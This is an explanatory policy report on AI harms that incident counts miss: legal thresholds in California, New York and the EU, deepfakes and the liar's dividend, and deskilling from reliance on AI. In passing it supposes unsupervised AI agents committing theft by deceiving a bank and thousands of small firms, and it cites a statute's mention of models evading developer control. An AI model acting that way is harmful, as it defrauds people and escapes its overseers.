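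Most cases came from the OECD, but Jiao and colleagues applied their own rule, under which an incident is "a discrete event or episode" that became public through credible reporting. The study therefore doesn't test whether the OECD's wider definition picks up slower harm. The codebook had labels for the erosion of trust in public information, societal destabilization, declining service quality and desensitization, but none was assigned to any incident. These zeros are only weak evidence, because coders could assign just one population-level harm to each case, and a dataset of harms to children is a poor place to look for falling trust in public information.

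The data do include slow harm to individual children, such as 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use. In another case, a fourteen-year-old talked with a companion chatbot for several months and then died by suicide. The coders recorded the loss of life as the harm and the chatbot's misleadingly human design as the main failure. The study points out that no single message in such a conversation has to break a safety rule. The conversations were recorded as an incident because the child died, and a child who only withdrew from friends over the same period would probably not have entered any catalog.

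Both research teams acknowledge that their method undercounts cumulative harm, but neither estimates by how much. The two studies are also hardly independent, because Jiao and colleagues modeled theirs on Li and colleagues' and used the same two catalogs, plus the OECD's. The studies give good reason not to be reassured by a low count, but they don't show that the uncounted harm is large. Jiao and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose incidents involving children. This would add missing incidents to the record, but it would still leave out harm that occurs without a distinct incident.

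### A billion dollars from a single incident

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a very large harm. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses must exceed $1 billion, and in both cases the harm must be one "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of three kinds of thing in that incident:

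- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent deceives a bank into transferring $1.2 billion. This is theft by false pretense above the limit, so a developer who could foresee it would have to treat it as a catastrophic risk. Now suppose copies of the same model, working for hundreds of unconnected customers, deceive 12,000 small firms out of $100,000 each over a year. The total loss is the same, but each theft is only one ten-thousandth of the limit, so the developer has no duty under this definition to plan for the combined loss. The firms may well be worse off than the bank, which has reserves and lawyers.

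A court might count the 12,000 thefts as a single incident, because the statute doesn't define "incident" separately. If one gang had run all the copies over one weekend, a prosecutor could argue that they were all part of one incident. That argument would be weaker if the thefts had only a flaw in the model in common. In insurance, a lot of money can depend on this kind of question. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder and his insurers fought for years over whether two planes had caused one insured event or two.

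New York will use the same definition from January 1, 2027. The amended Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's wording, including the single-incident requirement and the three kinds of conduct. The law firm Morrison Foerster also treats the definitions as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

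The bill that New York's legislature first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. It limited the ways in which a model could cause the harm, but the harm did not have to come from a single incident, so a prosecutor could at least have tried to add up the 12,000 thefts. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's, which introduced the single-incident wording.

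When California's lawmakers considered SB 53 in September 2025, they had an analysis that described gradual harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) has a separate passage on "systemic risks" from the widespread use of AI, such as disruption of the labor market and reliance on a few models that could fail everywhere at once. It also quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that persuasive AI systems could "erode consensus reality". But Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill the year before, and the sponsors had since cut the new one back in several ways to meet opponents' objections. The lawmakers chose a narrower target that they could pass and enforce, and it left out risks that the committee had described.

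### Europe's two definitions, and a company's rule

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so the threshold is far lower than California's, but the definition still applies only after one of these outcomes has occurred.

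The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" does not require an incident. It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A gradual loss of trust in recordings could qualify if it resulted from the capabilities of such models. Companies that provide models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

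European law can require a company to consider a slow harm in advance. But if the harm then occurs without any incident, the duty to report incidents doesn't apply. A regulator would have to learn of the harm from the company's next risk assessment or from someone outside the company.

The table applies each rule to the 12,000 thefts.

| Rule | Treatment of 12,000 thefts of $100,000 |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One entry, many or none, depending largely on press coverage |
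| AIAAIC repository | An entry for any theft that becomes public as a sudden event |
| OECD definition | Possibly one incident, as a series of events |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Not a catastrophic risk, unless a court treats them as a single incident |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Arguably one critical harm of $1.2 billion |
| EU "serious incident" | Up to 12,000 incidents, if $100,000 is serious harm to property |
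| EU "systemic risk" | No count, but possibly a risk that the company must assess in advance |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set criteria for which dangerous capabilities to track most closely. The harm had to be severe, which meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or there would be no feasible remedy.

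Because that criterion uses "or", a slow loss can meet it if nobody can repair the loss, so the April 2025 wording did not exclude unrecoverable decline. But the criterion would be hard to apply to such a decline in practice. The harm from each faked video can be repaired, and so can the state of trust after the first thousand. The loss becomes irreparable only after it crosses a threshold that may be impossible to locate beforehand. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

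### Five ways for a harm to go uncounted

Some harms produce no event to report. California's form for reporting a critical safety incident must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A radiologist who never learned to read scans without software could not give a date or describe an incident, because the harm didn't happen on a particular day and nobody did anything to her.

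Other harms consist of many events, each too small to report. The 12,000 thefts are one example, and the errors of a popular chatbot are another. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small chance of a false answer from such a chatbot can affect thousands of people. They have proposed recording repeated errors as "variants" of a known incident. A legislature could also lower its dollar limit, but the limit would have to drop to $100,000 to cover each theft, and the agency would then have to read 12,000 reports.

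Often nobody can say which system caused the harm. To blame an AI system, an investigator has to show that the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues warn that this may be impossible. Suppose a hospital's doctors have become worse at reading scans over ten years. In that time the hospital bought software from three companies, shortened its training and lost several senior staff. Each company could honestly claim that its product made little difference. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the developer's model would "materially contribute" to the harm, so if twenty AI products each played a minor part in a decline, there might be no responsible party.

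People also get used to harm. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. This is a *shifting baseline*, the habit of judging change against the recent past, so that a long decline looks normal at each step. Suppose an agency raises the alarm whenever trust in verified recordings falls by 15% within five years. If trust falls by 3% a year, it drops by only about 14% in any five years, so the agency never raises the alarm, even though half the trust is gone after 23 years.

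Catalogs that rely on the news also have a shifting baseline, because journalists report what is unusual. A newspaper that puts the first faked video of a mayor on its front page is unlikely to do the same for the four-hundredth. Jiao and colleagues include "normalized" harms among those that incident reporting tends to miss. The number of recorded fakes could therefore fall while the number in circulation rises. This may not happen soon, since Li and colleagues suspect that deepfake impersonations are currently overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand.

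The last cause is that some harms damage things nobody owns, such as the public's trust in recordings. Someone who loses money can complain to the police, and a mayor shown taking a bribe in a faked video can complain and perhaps sue. But a citizen who films a real bribe three years later, and finds that nobody believes the recording, has no claim against the people who made the earlier fakes. The thresholds in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover deaths, serious injuries and property, so they leave out lost trust and the loss of a profession's skill, because neither is anybody's property. The RAISE Act also excludes falls in the value of company shares, so even a loss of confidence that investors could price would not count.

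A harm can go uncounted for several of these reasons at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. If legislators deleted the words "single incident", the 12,000 thefts could count together as a $1.2 billion loss. The law would still not cover the radiologist's loss of skill, because she has lost no property and the software has done none of the three things the law lists.

### What incident thresholds are for

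The case for keeping a precise threshold is that people can enforce it. A developer in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering one. These deadlines work because the developer and the state can usually agree on when the period began. A company required to report that its product was "wearing down public trust" would not know when the 72 hours started, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company had missed the deadline.

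Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, give two examples of how companies respond when their reporting duties are unclear. The American road safety regulator once failed to make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that there were defects, gave confusing answers or claimed that the issue was unrelated to safety, and one of them later recalled vehicles over the same issues the regulator had identified. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies kept quiet even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. According to a 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

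If the threshold is too low, an agency that receives every product complaint may overlook the report that matters. Wei and Heim also find that few reporting systems both hold companies accountable and help an industry learn, because people who fear a fine are less candid. American aviation separates the two. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs a voluntary scheme that has received more than two million reports since 1975, while airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator. On this view, SB 53 is meant to hold companies accountable, and it is unfair to criticize it for failing to track a trend. An incident count would be a poor guide to trends anyway, since it usually doesn't come with a count of how often the systems were used.

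This is a persuasive defense of reporting deadlines, but both states also use the definition of catastrophic risk for other requirements. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must summarize those assessments when they release a new model. The single-incident wording limits what these documents have to cover, even though their deadlines don't depend on anyone recognizing an incident. A developer could comply fully without ever considering what millions of small harms from its model might do together.

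The EU's two definitions show that a law can tie reports to incidents and still require companies to assess a wider range of future risks. But the wider duty can be harder to enforce. California forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor can more easily prove a statement false if "catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly. An assessment of a model's effect on "society as a whole" could be so vague that nobody could show it to be wrong.

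California has no scheduled review of this choice. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's new oversight office, by contrast, may recommend changes to any part of the state's act in its annual report, due from 2028.

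## Is trust in recorded evidence wearing away?

Evidence on whether people are losing trust in recordings has to come mainly from experiments, court cases and opinion surveys, because incident catalogs can't show it.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, by the philosopher Rini (2020), gives the fullest account of what this trust does for a society. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from testimony, or other people's word. Testimony works fairly well because people who keep passing on falsehoods get a reputation as liars or fools. Recordings are the *epistemic backstop* for testimony ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge), and sometimes they correct it outright. For months in 1974, Richard Nixon and his aides denied that he had any early knowledge of the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the investigation,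 and he resigned within weeks.

Rini thinks a less obvious effect of recording matters more, which is that people describe an event more carefully when they know someone may have filmed it. After firing the FBI director James Comey in 2017, Donald Trump hinted on Twitter that he had tapes of their conversations. Trump later admitted that he had none, but many observers thought the possibility of tapes made Comey more believable, since it gave him a good reason to tell the truth.

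Recordings deter lies about public events more than lies about private life, because few people expect to be recorded at home. If recordings lost this effect, much of the damage would be invisible, because nobody could count the lies that people would once have been too cautious to tell.

### How genuine footage loses its weight

The process starts when recordings become easy to forge. Deepfakes are realistic recordings, produced by machine learning, of things that people never said or did. They reached the wider public in late 2017, and by the summer of 2019 one security firm had counted 15,000 of them online, 96% of them pornographic. Making one at that time took some skill and a decent computer, but now it takes only a typed sentence.

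Next, people learn how easy forgery has become. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that once fakes are easy to make, a video proves no more than a drawing does. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that one mayor in ten takes bribes, and that one corrupt mayor in five appears in a damaging video. If forgery is hard and one honest mayor in a thousand appears in such a video, 96% of the mayors in these videos are corrupt. If forgery is easy and one honest mayor in twenty appears in one, the figure drops to 31%. The genuine videos have not changed, but a viewer who knows these rates and cannot check further would be right to doubt them too.

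Guilty people can exploit doubt about recordings by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the *liar's dividend*. They predicted that it would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, because a skeptical audience can be persuaded to doubt real footage too.

Deepfakes can weaken trust in recordings even when nobody is fooled by one. In late 2018 the president of Gabon, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of sight for months. Some opponents said it was a deepfake. Rini considers that unlikely, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. She calls such disputes "backstop crises" and expects each one to make people wonder whether the next recording is real, whichever side turns out to be right.

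### Does it pay to cry "deepfake"?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers then gave most of them an invented response from the politician. In some versions the politician said that nobody can tell what is true amid so much misinformation, and in others accused opponents of a smear. A control group got no response. Afterwards, everyone said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

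Two of the experiments used both text and video. The table gives the gain in support over staying silent, in standard deviations.

| Scandal reported in | Date | Politician blames misinformation in general | Politician blames opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Video | November 2022 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

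For text, a single short statement had respectable effects. In the 2021 experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party.

Video held up much better than text against politicians' denials, as we would expect if people still treat recordings as a backstop. The comparison is imperfect, because politicians had to claim that someone had made a deepfake to dismiss a video but only had to deny a text story. The deepfake claim helped politicians only once, in the later experiment. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22% to 8%. Schiff and colleagues offer this drop as one possible explanation, but the later experiment also took place just after an election and drew on a different pool of people.

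Another of their experiments compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention fakes. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the flat denial (0.06) could easily have been chance. So the dividend may not be new. Perhaps lying about a scandal simply helps politicians, as it did long before deepfakes.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to call video safe from false deepfake claims, partly because half of the American videos were already somewhat familiar to viewers. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the video on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk, then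 gave them either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake to read. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologized.

That gap is large, but it is between lying and confessing to drunkenness at work, whereas the American video experiments compared lying with silence. Participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may be a penalty for confessing.

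A less prominent but more worrying result is that participants who had just read one politician's apology for his behavior were still unsure, on average, whether the video of it was real. They rated the video from 1 (not technically manipulated) to 7 (technically manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, and their average was 4.09. The question came with a definition of deepfakes, which may itself have made people suspicious.

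Grohmann and colleagues found that the deepfake claim had no effect on trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues also found no effect when they compared such claims with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after these claims than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the press got the story right. Participants in both studies read only one or two false claims, so neither study tested whether the effects accumulate over many.

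### Telling real from fake

Viewers can't protect trust in recorded evidence by relying on their own eyes. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded people's judgments, brain activity and eye movements as they watched real and fake clips, and found that none of these reliably distinguished the two. Participants correctly judged only 23% of the deepfakes of familiar people but 95% of one set of authentic clips, which suggests that people still tend to assume video is real. Some of the clips came from Celeb-DF, a collection from around 2020, so today's fakes are unlikely to be easier to spot.

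Suspicion of genuine footage does appear in other experiments. In *Do content warnings help people spot a deepfake?*, 34.1% of people who saw only authentic videos noticed something out of the ordinary, about the same as the 32.9% of people who saw a deepfake without a warning. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found that both distortions and the flaws left by deepfake software can lower a video's credibility. Genuine footage that has been forwarded through several messaging apps may also have many distortions.

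People's political loyalties also affect which recordings they doubt. In two randomized experiments reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), partisan bias affected people's judgments of authentic political video more than their judgments of fabricated video. If that holds generally, knowing that fakes exist gives partisans an excuse to reject real recordings they dislike.

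Chesney and Citron's prediction about education has some support. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a short video on how generative AI can produce either political disinformation or art. Those who watched a video became more likely to call news items false, but no better at telling false items from genuine ones. The items were headlines with pictures, though, and the videos gave no advice on how to recognize a fake.

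Practical training did better than general warnings. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of training on 1,200 Americans, such as showing them telltale signs or letting them practice with feedback. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points, and didn't reduce their trust in real images. So not every kind of education has to increase the liar's dividend. A general warning seems to make people doubt everything, while practice can teach them to doubt the fakes. But telltale signs disappear as the software improves, so people would have to keep retraining.

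Labels on fakes have limits as well. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfakes influenced even participants who believed the warning and knew that the video was fake. In research described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to believe the fakes but did not restore the politicians' reputations. Time may help more, since most of the bad feeling toward the politicians had faded by the end of the week. A single fake often seems to do only limited harm to the person in it.

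### Officials and litigants

In September 2025, Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated that it was real. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated political video, cites an Associated Press report of the episode. Trump also said that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. That same week, Venezuela's communications minister suggested that American footage of a strike on a boat was made with AI. Reuters ran initial checks on the footage and found no sign of manipulation. Officials clearly use this excuse, but two anecdotes can't establish that it works, or that officials use it more often than they once used "fake news".

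American courts have dealt with both faked recordings and claims that recordings might be fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that they couldn't vouch for recorded statements by Elon Musk because he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found the argument troubling, since any famous person could use it to disown what they had said, and moved to have Musk questioned under oath. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted what they said was video of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a flat voice, a blurry face and expressions that repeated every few seconds. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the case in September 2025. Both judges used powers they already had, but the fake in the second case was crude, and a better one would not have shown those flaws.

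Federal courts set a low bar for admitting a recording. The side that offers it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, such as a witness who recognizes the voice. The jury then decides how much to believe. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered two changes:

- Proposed Rule 707, which the committee opened to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert witnesses. It covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine, so it wouldn't settle a dispute over a suspected deepfake. Given the steps a federal rule has to pass, it could not take effect before December 2027.
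- A draft addition to Rule 901 does deal with deepfakes. Anyone challenging a recording would first have to produce real evidence that AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that it was more likely genuine than not. The committee held this draft in reserve, partly because few deepfakes had reached the courts.

The second draft would do the most to reduce the liar's dividend, because a lawyer could not cast doubt on a recording just by calling it a deepfake. It would also make things harder for a defendant who is the victim of a forgery and can't pay for an expert. Louisiana instead has required lawyers since August 2025 to make reasonable efforts to verify evidence before they offer it.

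### How people can repair trust in a recording

One approach is to prove that a recording is genuine instead of trying to catch every fake. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera that follows the standard computes a *hash* for each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The camera signs the hash with a secret key, together with details such as the time and the device. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If an editor crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds its own signed entry to the history stored in the file.

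A valid signature proves that a particular device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone could point a signing camera at a screen. Signing can also fail, as it did when a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image that should not have qualified. Nikon revoked its certificates in September 2025 as a result.

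The larger weakness is that the record often doesn't reach the viewer, because many platforms compress uploaded files and discard the attached data. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, and it did so in a place where few would look. The same autumn, the newsletter *Indicator* tested about 500 AI-generated posts, and platforms correctly labeled roughly 30%. Both tests used fakes, but when a genuine video loses its record in the same way, viewers can no longer use that record to check that the video is real.

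European law mainly addresses the other half of the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required those who use AI systems to generate deepfakes to disclose it, with an exception for evidently artistic or satirical work. Honest advertisers will comply, but a forger who wants to bring down a mayor won't, so viewers can infer very little from a missing label.

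Forensic examiners can check a picture that has no signature by looking for inconsistent shadows, signs of repeated compression, and the faint noise pattern that each camera sensor leaves. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron quote the forensics expert Hany Farid, who thought that a conclusive test was decades away. Farid also warned that forgers can train their software against examiners' tools. A skilled examiner can still often reach a useful verdict, especially with the original file, but the work takes time and few people can do it.

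Courts also rely on a *chain of custody*, a log of everyone who has held a piece of evidence between its collection and the trial. This log is fairly easy to keep for police body camera footage, which goes straight to a secure server where software can hash it on arrival. It may be impossible to establish for a bystander's clip that strangers have forwarded many times, unless the bystander keeps the phone and agrees to testify.

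Methods such as signatures and custody logs therefore protect institutions better than they protect the people who film them. Rini notes that reliable video has sometimes let marginalized groups confront a disbelieving public, as with smartphone footage of police violence against Black Americans. If viewers came to expect such proof, police departments could supply it more easily than a teenager with an old phone could. Average trust could recover while the people who most need recordings lose the benefit of them.

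Fact-checking is an easier form of repair, and it can work against denials. In another experiment by Schiff's team, it could cancel the benefit of falsely dismissing a true report as misinformation. This requires someone to check the claim and voters to hear the result.

### A lower level, or a continuing fall?

People faked photographs long before computers. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls had made with cardboard cutouts, and Stalin's retouchers removed disgraced comrades from official pictures. Photoshop later made retouching available to anyone, and society carried on. Rini takes this history seriously as an objection to worries about fake video, but gives four reasons to think video is different, including that it feels more like reality than a still does, that software can mass-produce fakes, and that software can also produce corroborating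 evidence on demand. Corroborating evidence settled a dispute in 2016, when the Trump campaign said that no camera had caught its manager grabbing a reporter. Journalists found two videos of it from different angles, and nobody could have forged both overnight.

Her fourth reason is the best. When people stopped trusting photographs, they could ask for video, which was also a check on testimony. No other kind of recording is an obvious check on video. Digitally signed files might become one someday, but only if the signatures are still intact when the files reach the viewer.

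Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both Rini's and Fallis's accounts, arguing in part that deepfakes are not especially good at producing believable political misinformation. That may be right, but much of Rini's argument would still hold, because it doesn't depend on anyone believing a fake.

People settled disputes before cameras existed, but Rini replies that nobody alive has lived in such a world, and that the old habits of weighing testimony may not come back easily or suit instant global communication. This is plausible for the general public but less convincing for courts, where lawyers cross-examine witnesses every day. American judges at first mostly admitted photographs as illustrations of what a witness had seen, with the witness swearing that the picture was accurate. They didn't widely accept pictures that no witness could confirm,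 such as film from an automatic camera, until the twentieth century. A court that lost confidence in video could return to the older practice and still decide cases, except those that depend on footage no witness can confirm.

The mayors example shows how trust could settle at a lower but stable level. Suppose reporters check every damaging video and expose nine in ten fakes without rejecting any real videos. The share of corrupt mayors among those in the remaining videos rises from 31% to 82%, which is worse than 96%, but a society could live with it. If the number of fakes then grew tenfold and reporters still caught nine in ten, which would take ten times as much checking, the share would fall back to 31%. To keep trust steady, reporters have to catch a larger share of fakes as the number of fakes grows, and a newsroom that can check only three videos a month will not be able to do that.

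Falling trust in recordings may discourage forgers, but it encourages people to dismiss real recordings as fake, which takes no effort and should work best when trust is lowest. Voters might eventually learn to discount these denials too, especially from politicians who blame deepfakes for every scandal, but nobody has run a long-term experiment to test this.

The trend data don't show a collapse, but they barely address the question, because the best-known long surveys ask about the news media rather than recordings. In Gallup's US surveys, about 70% of people trusted the mass media in the 1970s, 32% did in 2016 and 28% did in 2025. Nearly all of that fall came before the word "deepfake" existed. The Reuters Institute, which surveys dozens of countries, found trust in news steady at 40% from 2023 to 2025. In the control groups of the three experiments by Schiff and colleagues that recruited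 through the same platform, 28% trusted the media in February 2021, 33% about two months later and 23% in November 2022, but swings that large over such short periods may be mostly noise.

The closest thing to a trend in trust in recordings themselves comes from experiments on whether people benefit from dismissing real video as fake. They found no clear benefit in 2021, a small one in 2022 and a large one in 2024. However, each experiment used different participants, and the last used a different comparison, so the results can't be directly compared. Rini wrote in 2020 that within a few years people might have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers. Six years later, juries still watch video and broadcasters still build reports around it, which counts against a rapid collapse but is compatible with a slow loss.

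The loss of trust would be unrecoverable only if an institution that restores trust closed permanently. Courts are unlikely to close first, because the state funds them and they can compel witnesses to appear whether or not the public trusts video. Newsrooms and independent laboratories are more vulnerable because they depend on an audience that accepts their findings. Without that audience, a country could have excellent forensic science and still be unable to settle a public dispute outside a courtroom.

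## Does reliance on AI wear away human skill, and can the skill be regained?

A newsroom or laboratory that closes can reopen later if some people still know how to do its work. Reliance on AI could leave too few of them. *Deskilling* is the loss of a human ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. A radiologist who leaves her scans to software for five years gets rusty, but she can probably recover most of her skill by practicing. A trainee who has always used the software never learned to read scans alone, so he would need a teacher and perhaps several years. If hospitals stop taking trainees, the teachers will eventually retire with nobody to replace them.

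Only the loss of teachers could push a skill below its minimum viable level, where it keeps declining even after people stop using AI. The evidence for this loss is also the weakest, because a profession takes decades to run out of teachers, while researchers can test within months whether a doctor has become rusty or a student has failed to learn.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considered chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate. That usually includes taking over when something goes wrong, yet the automation has removed the daily practice that would have prepared the operator to take over.

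An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few smooth adjustments. One who is out of practice overshoots, and the output swings around the target. He can't easily tell whether a fault in the plant or his own clumsiness is causing the swings. Because he takes over only when something is already wrong, he needs more skill than manual operators once needed on an ordinary day.

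Knowledge fades, as physical skill does, because people recall best what they use often. Manual operators would also arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Monitoring an automatic system is difficult too, because even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control, so Bainbridge thought that automatic systems should make their failures obvious.

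She also reported a concern that the first automated systems, supervised by people who had once run the plants by hand, were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". A company that tests a new system with veteran staff could therefore get much better results than it would with the same system twenty years later.

Bainbridge suggested having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in general problem-solving. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practice.

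### Experts who get out of practice

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

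Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

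Something other than the software could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this workload might explain the result. The results with AI give his suggestion some support. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but a decline both with and without AI is easier to explain if doctors were busier or their patients had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed between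 the two sets of unaided examinations.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, this last rate was about the same as the first.

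Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. This explanation fits both results, but the Norwegian trial can't exclude a modest lasting loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with odds of finding a polyp up to 24% lower than before. It also didn't count smaller polyps, which doctors might be more likely to miss if their skills had declined. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after the software arrived, although doctors may also have improved for other reasons over that time.

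Airlines have used automation for much longer. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

In an earlier experiment with 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even in pilots who said they rarely practiced them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues likewise found that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones. Most of the work that people now hand to AI is mental,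 so the hand-flying results may understate how much skill people lose by relying on it.

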